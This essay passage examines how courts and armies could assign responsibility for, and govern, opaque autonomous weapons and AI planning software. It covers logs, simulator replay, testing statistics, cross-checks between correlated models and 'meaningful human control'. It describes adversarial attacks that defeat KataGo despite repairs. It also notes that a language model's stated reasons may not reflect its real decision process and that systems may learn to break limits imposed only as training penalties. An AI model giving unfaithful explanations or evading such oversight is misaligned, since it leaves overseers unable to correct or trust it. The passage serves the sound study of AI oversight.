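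A log can show what the drone's sensors recorded and when the supervisor received a warning, but not why the drone took its route. Bo and colleagues note that Britain and the United States expect automatic records to help investigations, and that some experts have proposed a "glass box" that would let investigators see what a system did and on what basis. But a log stored only on the drone may be lost with it, and a drone without a radio link can't send a copy. A recorder built to survive a crash, like those in airliners, would help.

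Some of the most useful records stay at headquarters, including the test results, the legal review, the manual and the name of whoever approved the flight. If the review allowed the drone to be used only over open country and an officer sent it over a village, the review would be good evidence of what the officer knew. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients say how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide. People would study a system in simulations and exercises, then authorise its actions in advance, and a legal review could examine the directive after an incident. Devitt acknowledges that a directive may not fully explain behaviour that emerges unexpectedly. But it would show who accepted the risk and what they had been told, which is often what a court most needs to know.

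Replaying the flight in a simulator can help explain the drone's behaviour. Suppose the army kept a copy of the drone's software, and engineers rebuild the flight from maps, weather reports and the known position of the radar. They run it 1,000 times with small changes, and the drone crosses the village in 940 runs. When they delete the houses and repeat the runs, it takes that route in only 30. Such results would be strong evidence that the houses attracted the drone, and would give the army good reason to change the software.

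They would be weaker evidence about the flight that killed the villagers. If the drone's sensor data burned with it, the engineers can show only what the software tends to do in similar conditions. They also need the right version of the software, and a weapon that keeps learning after launch may no longer match the copy at headquarters. Bo and colleagues report that some states have said they would never use such weapons. Bathaee adds that investigators can probe only some opaque systems in this way. They can roughly rank which inputs mattered in a "weak" black box but not in a "strong" one, although Bathaee describes these categories as idealisations.

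The machine's own explanations are the least reliable of the three kinds of evidence. In *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an essay in the Columbia Law Review, Ashley Deeks argues that judges should demand explanations when algorithms affect their cases. That demand is sensible if the judge treats the explanation as a claim to test. A language model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its decision, so investigators should use them mainly to decide what to replay.

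An investigator cannot establish what the commander was thinking from a log, replay or explanation of the software alone. The investigator has to combine them with messages and testimony, just as the prosecutors combined Coscia's trading record with his programmer's account.

Bo and colleagues also describe complaints that armies tend to treat each incident separately and fail to learn from earlier ones. This would be especially damaging with opaque weapons. One flight over a village could be chance, but investigators would see a pattern in ten, even if every drone had burned.

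### When the machine's advice is surprising

Simpson disputes the common assumption that a person in the loop settles the question of responsibility by approving the attack. A ship's gun, for example, might have to hit 1,000 targets in five seconds and fire only while an operator holds down a button. The operator would approve every shot but couldn't judge any of them. Simpson thinks it would be exploitative for the military to avoid responsibility by making that operator liable for the gun's mistakes.

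Simpson argues that surprising advice has the same effect even without such time pressure. When planning software recommends something that contradicts accepted military practice, commanders can't use that practice to judge the recommendation. They can only ask how reliable the software is in general, and the people who tested it, bought it and approved it for operations are mainly responsible for establishing that. If commanders use the software as instructed and the plan goes badly, most of the responsibility, and any blame, belongs to the institutions that authorised the software.

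Simpson extends this to unsurprising advice, and to praise as well as blame. If an army approves software for planning battles, its generals will no longer deserve much credit for winning them.

The argument is persuasive for an operator who only has to press a button. It is less persuasive for a commander who has a staff and a few hours to review a plan, because Simpson seems to underestimate how much of the plan's reasoning they can check. The commander also has legal duties that no procurement office can take over, such as judging whether an attack is proportionate. Simpson is therefore more convincing about plans that risk failure or the lives of the army's own soldiers than about plans that endanger civilians.

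### Deaths without blame

Simpson also argues that some wrongful deaths may leave nobody blameworthy. Somebody is always responsible for a weapon, but responsible people can make a justified decision that turns out badly. Simpson relies on "wide proportionality", which weighs the harm an act may do to innocent people against the good expected from it. An army might justify using a weapon that will occasionally mistake a civilian for a soldier.

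This permission holds only if the weapon poses less risk to noncombatants than an army without it would, and only if that risk is as low as technology allows. An army may not protect its own soldiers by moving the danger onto civilians.

The opposing view is that fielding an opaque weapon can itself be wrong. If you drive with your eyes closed, not seeing the pedestrian is no defence. Bo and colleagues raise a similar point when they ask whether it would be lawful to field a weapon whose design prevents its users from foreseeing its effects. Developers may share the blame. Northeastern University's *Who is at fault when systems powered by AI put humans in danger?* (2021) describes work by the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues on foreseeable failures in autonomous systems, such as when developers don't tell the buyer about the many ways a system might fail to identify objects.

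Some invented numbers show how much depends on testing. Suppose thorough trials find that a weapon wrongly attacks civilians in 1 of every 500 uses. A commander who orders one attack has a 99.8% chance of avoiding this. But a ministry that expects 2,000 attacks should expect about four such mistakes, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.998²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

A mistake may surprise the commander, but it can't surprise the ministry. The ministry might still be blameless by Simpson's standard. If soldiers without the weapon would have made ten such mistakes, and nobody could build a safer version, the ministry had a good reason to use the weapon even if no engineer could explain the errors.

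Now suppose the ministry never ran the trials. It would have no error rate to compare with that of its soldiers and no grounds for calling the deaths acceptable. The comparison with driving blind fits this ministry much better than the ministry that tested its weapon carefully but couldn't explain it. Opacity makes an army culpable for fielding a weapon mainly when it keeps the army from knowing how often, and in what conditions, the weapon will fail.

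### Beyond individual intent

Even officials at the ministry that never tested its weapon would be difficult to prosecute. They may have known that somebody would probably die by mistake, but not who or in which attack. In the November 2026 essay on autonomous killing, Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that this is a basic weakness in international criminal law, because it looks for human intent behind a specific attack. The operators "selected a target category, not a victim" in the Zaporizhzhia case, in which a Russian drone killed three civilians.

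Castellanos-Jankiewicz therefore proposes rules that don't depend on individual intent. States that field unpredictable weapons would have enforceable obligations, and the companies that build them would be liable. Castellanos-Jankiewicz criticises the UN experts' report of September 2026 for giving these companies no responsibility, and also argues that if jamming cuts a drone's radio link, only what people did before launch affects liability, so the operators could escape blame for what the drone does next.

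The essay overstates one problem when it says that nobody can verify what a jammed drone saw or targeted, even afterwards. That may often be true, but in Zaporizhzhia, investigators recovered the drone's computer and examined its code. Requiring weapons to carry a recorder that can survive a crash would make such evidence less dependent on luck.

The proposal for states also departs less from existing law than it may seem to, because state responsibility already generally doesn't require individual intent. A treaty could still add a great deal by settling the dispute between the United States and Switzerland over malfunctions. It could require a state to pay whenever its autonomous weapon killed civilians in an attack that would have been unlawful if a soldier had carried it out deliberately. The families would then have to prove what the weapon did, but not why. Kwik and Van Engers note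 that several writers reject liability without fault in military settings. Another possible objection is that an army might treat the payments as a routine expense, but having to pay after every mistake would also give it a reason to find the cause.

Liability for companies would be a larger change, and it would need limits. The Zaporizhzhia drone used a commercially available Nvidia chip, and it would make little sense to blame a chip maker for what a buyer's software did. The case is much stronger against a developer that knew its software confused buses with rocket launchers and didn't tell the army. Proving what the developer knew would require its test results and emails, which companies would probably try to protect as commercial secrets.

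## Can people govern a weapon they do not understand?

Governability is meant to prevent harm to civilians, whereas courts and compensation schemes act only after it has happened. To govern a weapon, people have to set limits on what it may do, notice when it departs from its intended function, and stop it in time. These tasks require different kinds of understanding, and some require very little knowledge of the software.

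### What each job requires

Setting limits on a weapon requires knowledge of the mission and the law more than knowledge of neural networks. But someone still has to think of each limit, as with the rule against flying over villages.

A supervisor needs to know what to expect of a weapon to notice when it does something else. They might expect certain tactics, such as the drone flying up the valley floor, or certain effects, such as the drone staying a kilometre from any house. Expectations about tactics are unreliable when the army bought the machine because it finds tactics people wouldn't. Expectations about effects work better because they apply whatever route the drone takes.

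Devitt says live supervision tends to fail when one person has many systems to watch, when a system acts faster than anyone can react, or when it acts so slowly that the supervisor's attention drifts. Devitt suggests that supervisors watch simulations beforehand at a different speed. They could watch a fast cyber-defence system in slow motion and work through each decision, or watch a slow underwater surveillance drone speeded up. This should give them a better idea of how the systems normally behave, at least in the situations the simulations include.

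To stop a weapon, people need to know how long they have. Suppose the drone is flying at 50 metres a second when it turns towards the village from 600 metres away. The supervisor has 12 seconds to stop it. If the supervisor takes five seconds to notice the turn and six to decide, and the drone needs two more to receive the order and change course, it will already be above the first houses. An alarm that sounded when the drone was a kilometre farther away would add 20 seconds.

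People also need to know what happens after they stop a weapon. A drone can fly home, but if a ship's gun stops firing during a missile attack, the ship may be lost. Plans can be harder to stop than weapons. If software had devised General Grant's plan for Vicksburg, and a worried General Sherman had switched it off halfway, the army would have been deep in enemy territory without a supply line, and nobody would have known how to finish the plan. A staff that can't follow a machine's plan should at least find out which steps the army can't undo.

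### Brilliance or breakdown?

Simpson imagines planning software that sends a tank into a town where an army would normally send infantry. Tanks are vulnerable in towns because enemy soldiers can get close to them. The software may have calculated that there are almost no enemy soldiers in the streets, and that a tank is fast and powerful enough to take the positions the enemy is still preparing near a crucial bridge. Or it may have failed to process last night's report of enemy infantry. The commander would see the same arrow on the map in either case, and could not tell from it which had happened.

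The central difficulty in governing a machine that devises its own tactics is that its best moves may look like mistakes, as AlphaGo's move 37 did, so a supervisor can't find the real mistakes by looking for strange moves.

A commander can sometimes act sensibly without knowing whether a strange recommendation is an improvement or a malfunction. Suppose the software makes 100 strange recommendations, of which 90 are better than the staff's own plans and 10 are malfunctions. Rejecting all 100 is better than accepting them all if the average malfunction does more than nine times as much harm as the average improvement does good. If each improvement saves an hour and a malfunction could destroy a village, the commander should reject them all. If the software is aiming a ship's gun at incoming missiles, rejecting its advice may be more dangerous. However, the calculation depends on the share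 of recommendations that are malfunctions, which nobody will know for a new machine in a new war.

Contradictions in a system's answers can reveal some failures even when people can't tell which answer is right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. It also found that GPT-4 forecast sports records that moved back and forth over time, although a record can only improve. A staff could rerun the tank plan with more enemy infantry in the town. If the forecast chance of success went up, something would be wrong with the software. But a system can be consistent and still be mistaken, as the drone was in its preference for houses.

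### A box on the map

Suppose the army confines the drone to a rectangle of 10 by 4 kilometres, a flight of 40 minutes, and attacks on mobile rocket launchers. These limits would prevent a good deal of harm. The drone couldn't fly into the next valley or attack a farm truck that it had correctly recognised as a truck, and the staff would have to predict civilians' movements over only 40 minutes.

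Some limits hold however strangely the software behaves, provided engineers build them outside the part that learns. A drone that carries two missiles can't fire three. A simple separate device can turn the drone back at the edge of its permitted area whatever the neural network outputs, unless the enemy jams or fakes the satellite signal the device uses to locate itself. A limit that exists only as a penalty during training is much weaker, because the software may learn to break it when the gain outweighs the penalty.

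But the flight over the village breaks none of the three limits. The village is inside the rectangle, the flight takes 18 minutes, and the drone is looking for launchers. Other harmful tactics would also stay within the limits. For example, the drone might learn to wait until a launcher stops moving, because a stationary target is easier to hit. If launchers in this valley stop mostly in towns, the drone would then attack them where civilians are most likely to be hurt.

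The army could add a rule that the drone must not fly or fire within a kilometre of a house. This would prevent both tactics, though it would also make launchers in towns safe from attack. The large advantage of such a rule over a list of forbidden tactics is that it covers tactics nobody has thought of. It still depends on knowing where people are, and a family sheltering in a tent may not be on the map.

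Limits work best where there is little to harm. Wood thinks opacity need not be a problem in software for fights between jet fighters, because the software is much less likely to attack the wrong target there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, similarly point out that designers can give a self-driving car a separate lane if it can't deal safely with cyclists. An army can keep a weapon away from civilians by using it far out at sea, but it usually can't separate them this way.

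Tight limits also have a drawback, since they remove the freedom a weapon needs to produce unexpected tactics. A weapon that may attack only one type of warship in an empty stretch of sea probably doesn't need to explain its choices, but it has few opportunities to produce an exceptionally good tactic.

### Three hundred flawless trials

Armies mainly rely on testing to find out what a weapon does within its limits. Suppose the drone completes 300 independent trials without a failure. If it fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance at 5% gives:

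(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099

If the true failure rate were above about 1%, the drone would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time. The army can therefore say with 95% confidence that the drone fails in no more than about 1% of uses.

For many trials, dividing 3 by the number of flawless trials gives nearly the same bound. The army would need about 30,000 flawless trials to support a claim of one failure in 10,000 uses. Forty flawless flights rule out only failure rates above about 7%.

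The trials also have to be independent, and 300 flights up the same valley on similar afternoons may provide little more information than a few. The bound applies only to conditions like those tested. Testers can also count only the failures they recognise, and the crew that watched the drone's forty test flights probably recorded all forty as successes.

Wood expects responsible developers to test a weapon in as many situations as they can and to search hard for problems, and assumes that the weapon doesn't keep learning in the field. These are reasonable conditions for trusting a test record, but an enemy will try to create a situation that the testers missed.

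### What a winning record can hide

ELF OpenGo, a Go program, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Even if the games were independent, 20 straight wins rule out only a loss rate above about 14% against such players. The bigger weakness of the record turned out to be that none of these opponents played in the way that beats the program.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to defeat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their program trained only against KataGo and could run KataGo's network on any position. Its training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

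Wang and colleagues' first attacker tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The trick worked when KataGo searched ahead very little or not at all. The researchers then added a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. They trained a second attacker against the repaired program. The new attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. This attacker loses to amateurs, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, which was set to play well above the level of the best humans.

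More calculation made KataGo harder to beat but didn't remove the flaw. It still lost 36 of 50 games when it ran 10 million steps of search before each move, a search that would take over an hour on a good home computer.

For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before it lost the ring. A supervisor relying on that figure would have learned of the danger too late. An amateur might have seen the danger much earlier, but would then have had to overrule a program that normally beats every human. The amateur could not have been sure that leaving the ring undefended was a mistake, rather than a strong move that people did not yet understand, like move 37.

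People, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before. They found it by deliberately trying to beat the program, without first having to explain how its network worked. Once found, the flaw was easy to understand. One of the team, a Go expert, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without help from a computer.

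Repairing the flaw was much harder. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developers had added positions from the ring attack to its training. The original attacker then won no games, but with some further training it won 92%, and this took only 8% as much computing power as the defence.
- Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and repair. A new version of the ring attack still won 90% of the time.
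- They also trained a program with a different type of neural network, and the ring attack beat that one too.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays opponents like itself gains little from exploring unfamiliar positions. If they are right, weapons that learn tactics by self-play may have similar flaws.

The evidence comes from a board game, and an enemy would need a copy of a weapon's software to practise against it in the same way. It might get one by capturing a drone. The computer in the drone that killed three people at the gas station in Zaporizhzhia was not encrypted. An army should therefore have its own team, with full access to the software, try to defeat each new weapon before an enemy can. Such a team can find flaws without being able to explain the weapon's strategy, though the work on KataGo suggests that a flaw may be hard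 to fix permanently even after it is found.

### Asking three machines

Hill and Blair propose having machines check one another. Several independently developed systems would analyse the same problem, and a plan would reach the commander only if it passed the comparison. They borrow the idea from artillery, which fires only when separate calculations of the aim agree within a set tolerance. If the systems disagree, people investigate, much as gunners use the first shell's miss to correct their aim. Hill and Blair think the checks could run at machine speed and spare people from reviewing every recommendation.

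The arithmetic is attractive if the systems make mistakes independently. If each of three systems is wrong 10% of the time, all three are wrong together in

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1% of cases. But perhaps all three learned in simulators in which gunners never fire at aircraft above houses. If a shared flaw like this misleads all three in 5% of cases, they are wrong together at least 5% of the time, or 50 times as often. Each system would still be wrong only 10% of the time, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference.

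Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company tended to have more errors in common. More accurate models, which are the ones an army would want to buy, also tended to share more errors, even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions.

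Some of this agreement may come from how hard the questions are. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models will agree more often than chance predicts if both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, even if nothing else connects them. This matters for measuring how alike the models are, but it should not reassure a commander much. If all three systems get hard situations wrong together, the cross-check fails when the commander most needs it.

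Go provides a more direct warning about shared weaknesses. Human players have used the ring attack to beat KataGo, ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai, so a panel of these programs might have agreed that a losing position was safe. Separate development did give some protection. The attacker that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though people who understood the attack could adapt it much better.

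Engineers might be able to build systems that fail in different situations. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies the theoretical limits of doing this. It cites earlier work showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. An army would then need to choose systems for their differences as well as their accuracy.

Even if the machines' errors are independent, the comparison with artillery is weaker for strategy. Separate calculations of a gun's aim should agree because they describe the same shell and target, but two good planners can recommend different plans without either being wrong. Gunners can also see where a missed shot landed, whereas a commander can't tell from a disagreement between two machines which one is mistaken. The commander would have to compare the two plans and might understand neither.

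A requirement for consensus may also block the plans that Hill and Blair most want to use. If one system finds a brilliant move and the other two miss it, the move fails the check. Cross-checks are better at catching occasional malfunctions than at recognizing brilliant moves. They would be most useful for questions with one right answer, such as whether an object in a picture is a rocket launcher.

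### Dogs and their handlers

Wood would rely mainly on people who know a particular machine very well. Wood wants armies to think of them as "handlers" instead of users, and to give each AI-enabled weapon, or small group of linked weapons, a dedicated handler who would ideally train with it. Wood models this role on the handler of a combat assault dog. A good handler can't read the dog's mind but knows when it will behave normally, when it may do something unexpected, and when it will predictably misbehave. An animal psychologist may know more about why dogs act as they do and still be worse than the handler at predicting what this dog will do.

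Wood also distinguishes between predicting what a machine will do and predicting what it will do in a given situation. Nobody can predict a drone's exact path through an unmapped tunnel, because nobody knows what is in there. Its handler may still know how it reacts to a blocked passage, which is as much as we can expect to know about a soldier sent into the same tunnel.

The best illustration is Wood's dog, Buddy, who has at least six kinds of sniffing. One kind means he is looking for a place to relieve himself. Another means he has found food, and Wood has to leash him immediately. A stranger would just see a dog sniffing. Telling the stranger that the second kind is "faster and more frantic" wouldn't help much, because they have never seen Buddy's ordinary sniffing.

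This is a persuasive case for the value of familiarity, but it doesn't show that people can do without reasons. Wood knows why Buddy is sniffing and says the reason determines what the owner should do. That reason is an explanation, even if Wood couldn't put all the evidence for it into words. The crew that watched the drone's forty flights had no such explanation for what it did.

Wood acknowledges that machines differ from animals in many ways, and several of these differences make machines harder to handle. A dog's body shows much of what it will do next, but KataGo's forecast stayed above 99% as its position collapsed. A software update can make a handler's experience out of date overnight, whereas a dog changes little from week to week. If 500 drones run the same software, they all have the same fault, although their handlers also have 500 times as many flights to learn from. If each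 handler looked after five drones, the army would need 100 handlers, which might defeat the purpose of buying drones.

The proposal suits a weapon with a narrow job that the same crew uses every week. It is much harder to apply to planning software, because a headquarters may fight only a few campaigns in a decade. Apart from exercises against a mock enemy, its staff would have few chances to learn how the software behaves.

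### Tracking and tracing

A person can predict an avalanche without controlling it, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require more than predictability. They use a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions to derive two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and requires that people be able to verify this. If the presence of children is a reason to call off an attack, the system has to detect children when they are there, avoid reporting them when they aren't, and change its behaviour accordingly. The condition concerns what the system would do if the facts were different, so a good record isn't enough to meet it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that sorts photographs of wolves and huskies without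 error by checking for snow in the background, but would call a husky in the snow a wolf.

The drone fails this condition because its software had learned to seek out houses, even though its commanders had a strong reason to keep it away from them.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. They need not be watching at the moment of attack. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car but is still responsible for a crash because of the earlier decision to drink.

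The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Programmers may know a weapon's weaknesses but assume that commanders will allow for them, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In that case nobody meets the condition, even though people in the organisation collectively know all the relevant facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can meet it without much better training, since they would have to judge everything from the weapon's range to whether an enemy could tamper with its software.

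Neither condition requires a weapon to explain each decision. Tracing requires someone to understand the weapon's capabilities and effects, and testers can check tracking by changing the facts and observing the result. But they would catch the snow problem only if they thought to test a photograph of a husky in snow, and an explanation of what the software responds to could give them that idea. On this account, explanations matter mostly as evidence that a weapon responds to the right things.

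Engineers can't easily turn these conditions into a checklist. *Meaningful human control* (2021) treats them as high-level design requirements and observes that nobody had yet specified the general properties a system needs to meet them. Whether a system meets them also depends on which reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack controls it, because it responds to that commander's bad reasons. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a stricter view, on which a system must respond to the reasons people ought to have, not just those they act on.

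*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* also argues that a system can track people's immediate reasons perfectly but fail to track their more distant ones. A drone might follow every instruction about a rocket launcher and still turn the whole valley against the army, when the general had hoped to win the people's support. A supervisor can check whether an attack follows orders by watching it, but may have to understand the plan to see what a series of such attacks will lead to.

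### A duty to follow the machine?

All of these safeguards are meant to contain the danger of an unexplained plan. Simpson worries more that a commander will reject an unexplained plan that would have worked. He argues that commanders have a duty to follow a machine's plan if it would achieve the objective better or at less risk, and "this is known within their military".

The argument rests on a comparison with medicine. If nobody can explain why a computer recommends a treatment, a patient may refuse it and accept a worse chance of recovery, because the risk is the patient's own. When a commander refuses a better plan because nobody can explain it, the soldiers bear the risk. They accepted a great deal of danger when they joined, and in return their superiors must expose them only to the danger that the campaign requires. Simpson concludes that a commander isn't free to give up a better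 outcome for "softer" values, such as being able to explain the basis of a decision.

If a strategy that people don't understand would save lives, that is a serious challenge to anyone who insists on explanation. An officer who loses 50 soldiers with a familiar plan, when a strange one would have lost 20, can hardly justify the choice to the soldiers' families by saying that the familiar plan made sense.

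But the duty applies only when the army knows that the plan is better, and other parts of Simpson's chapter suggest that it will rarely know this. Practice with the software reduces the need for trust but doesn't remove it, because a training exercise doesn't include the real enemy, who will also adapt once the war starts. Simpson writes that nobody can know in advance whether a surprising plan is less risky than the plans people would have chosen. The army can't find out afterwards either, because it will have tried only one of them.

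An army might know instead that the software's plans are better on average. That could still mislead a commander about a strange plan. Suppose the staff's own plans succeed 70% of the time, and the software has this record:

| Type of plan | Plans | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 765 | 85% |
| Strange | 100 | 35 | 35% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

The software beats the staff overall, but its strange plans fail about two times in three. A commander who followed them because of the 80% figure would probably be making a mistake, unless the staff's plans did even worse in the same situations. To establish a duty to follow strange plans, the army would need a separate record of how they perform. Strange plans are uncommon by definition, so collecting that record would take a long time.

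Explanation also has practical value. If the staff ask why the tank is going into the town and discover that the software missed last night's report, asking may have saved the crew.

The argument from consent doesn't extend to civilians, who never agreed to take risks for the campaign. Simpson says that commanders must minimise the danger to civilians too. But as with the bridge beside the crowded market, a commander who knows only that the chance of success is higher still doesn't know what advantage to weigh against civilian deaths.

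The duty is most convincing for tasks like clearing mines or routing supply trucks, where an army can build a long record that includes odd-looking plans, and where a failure endangers mainly machines and soldiers. A commander who rejected a proven route because nobody could explain it would be wasting lives. A surprising plan for a new campaign against a new enemy has no such record, so a commander who can't get an explanation has good reason to refuse it.
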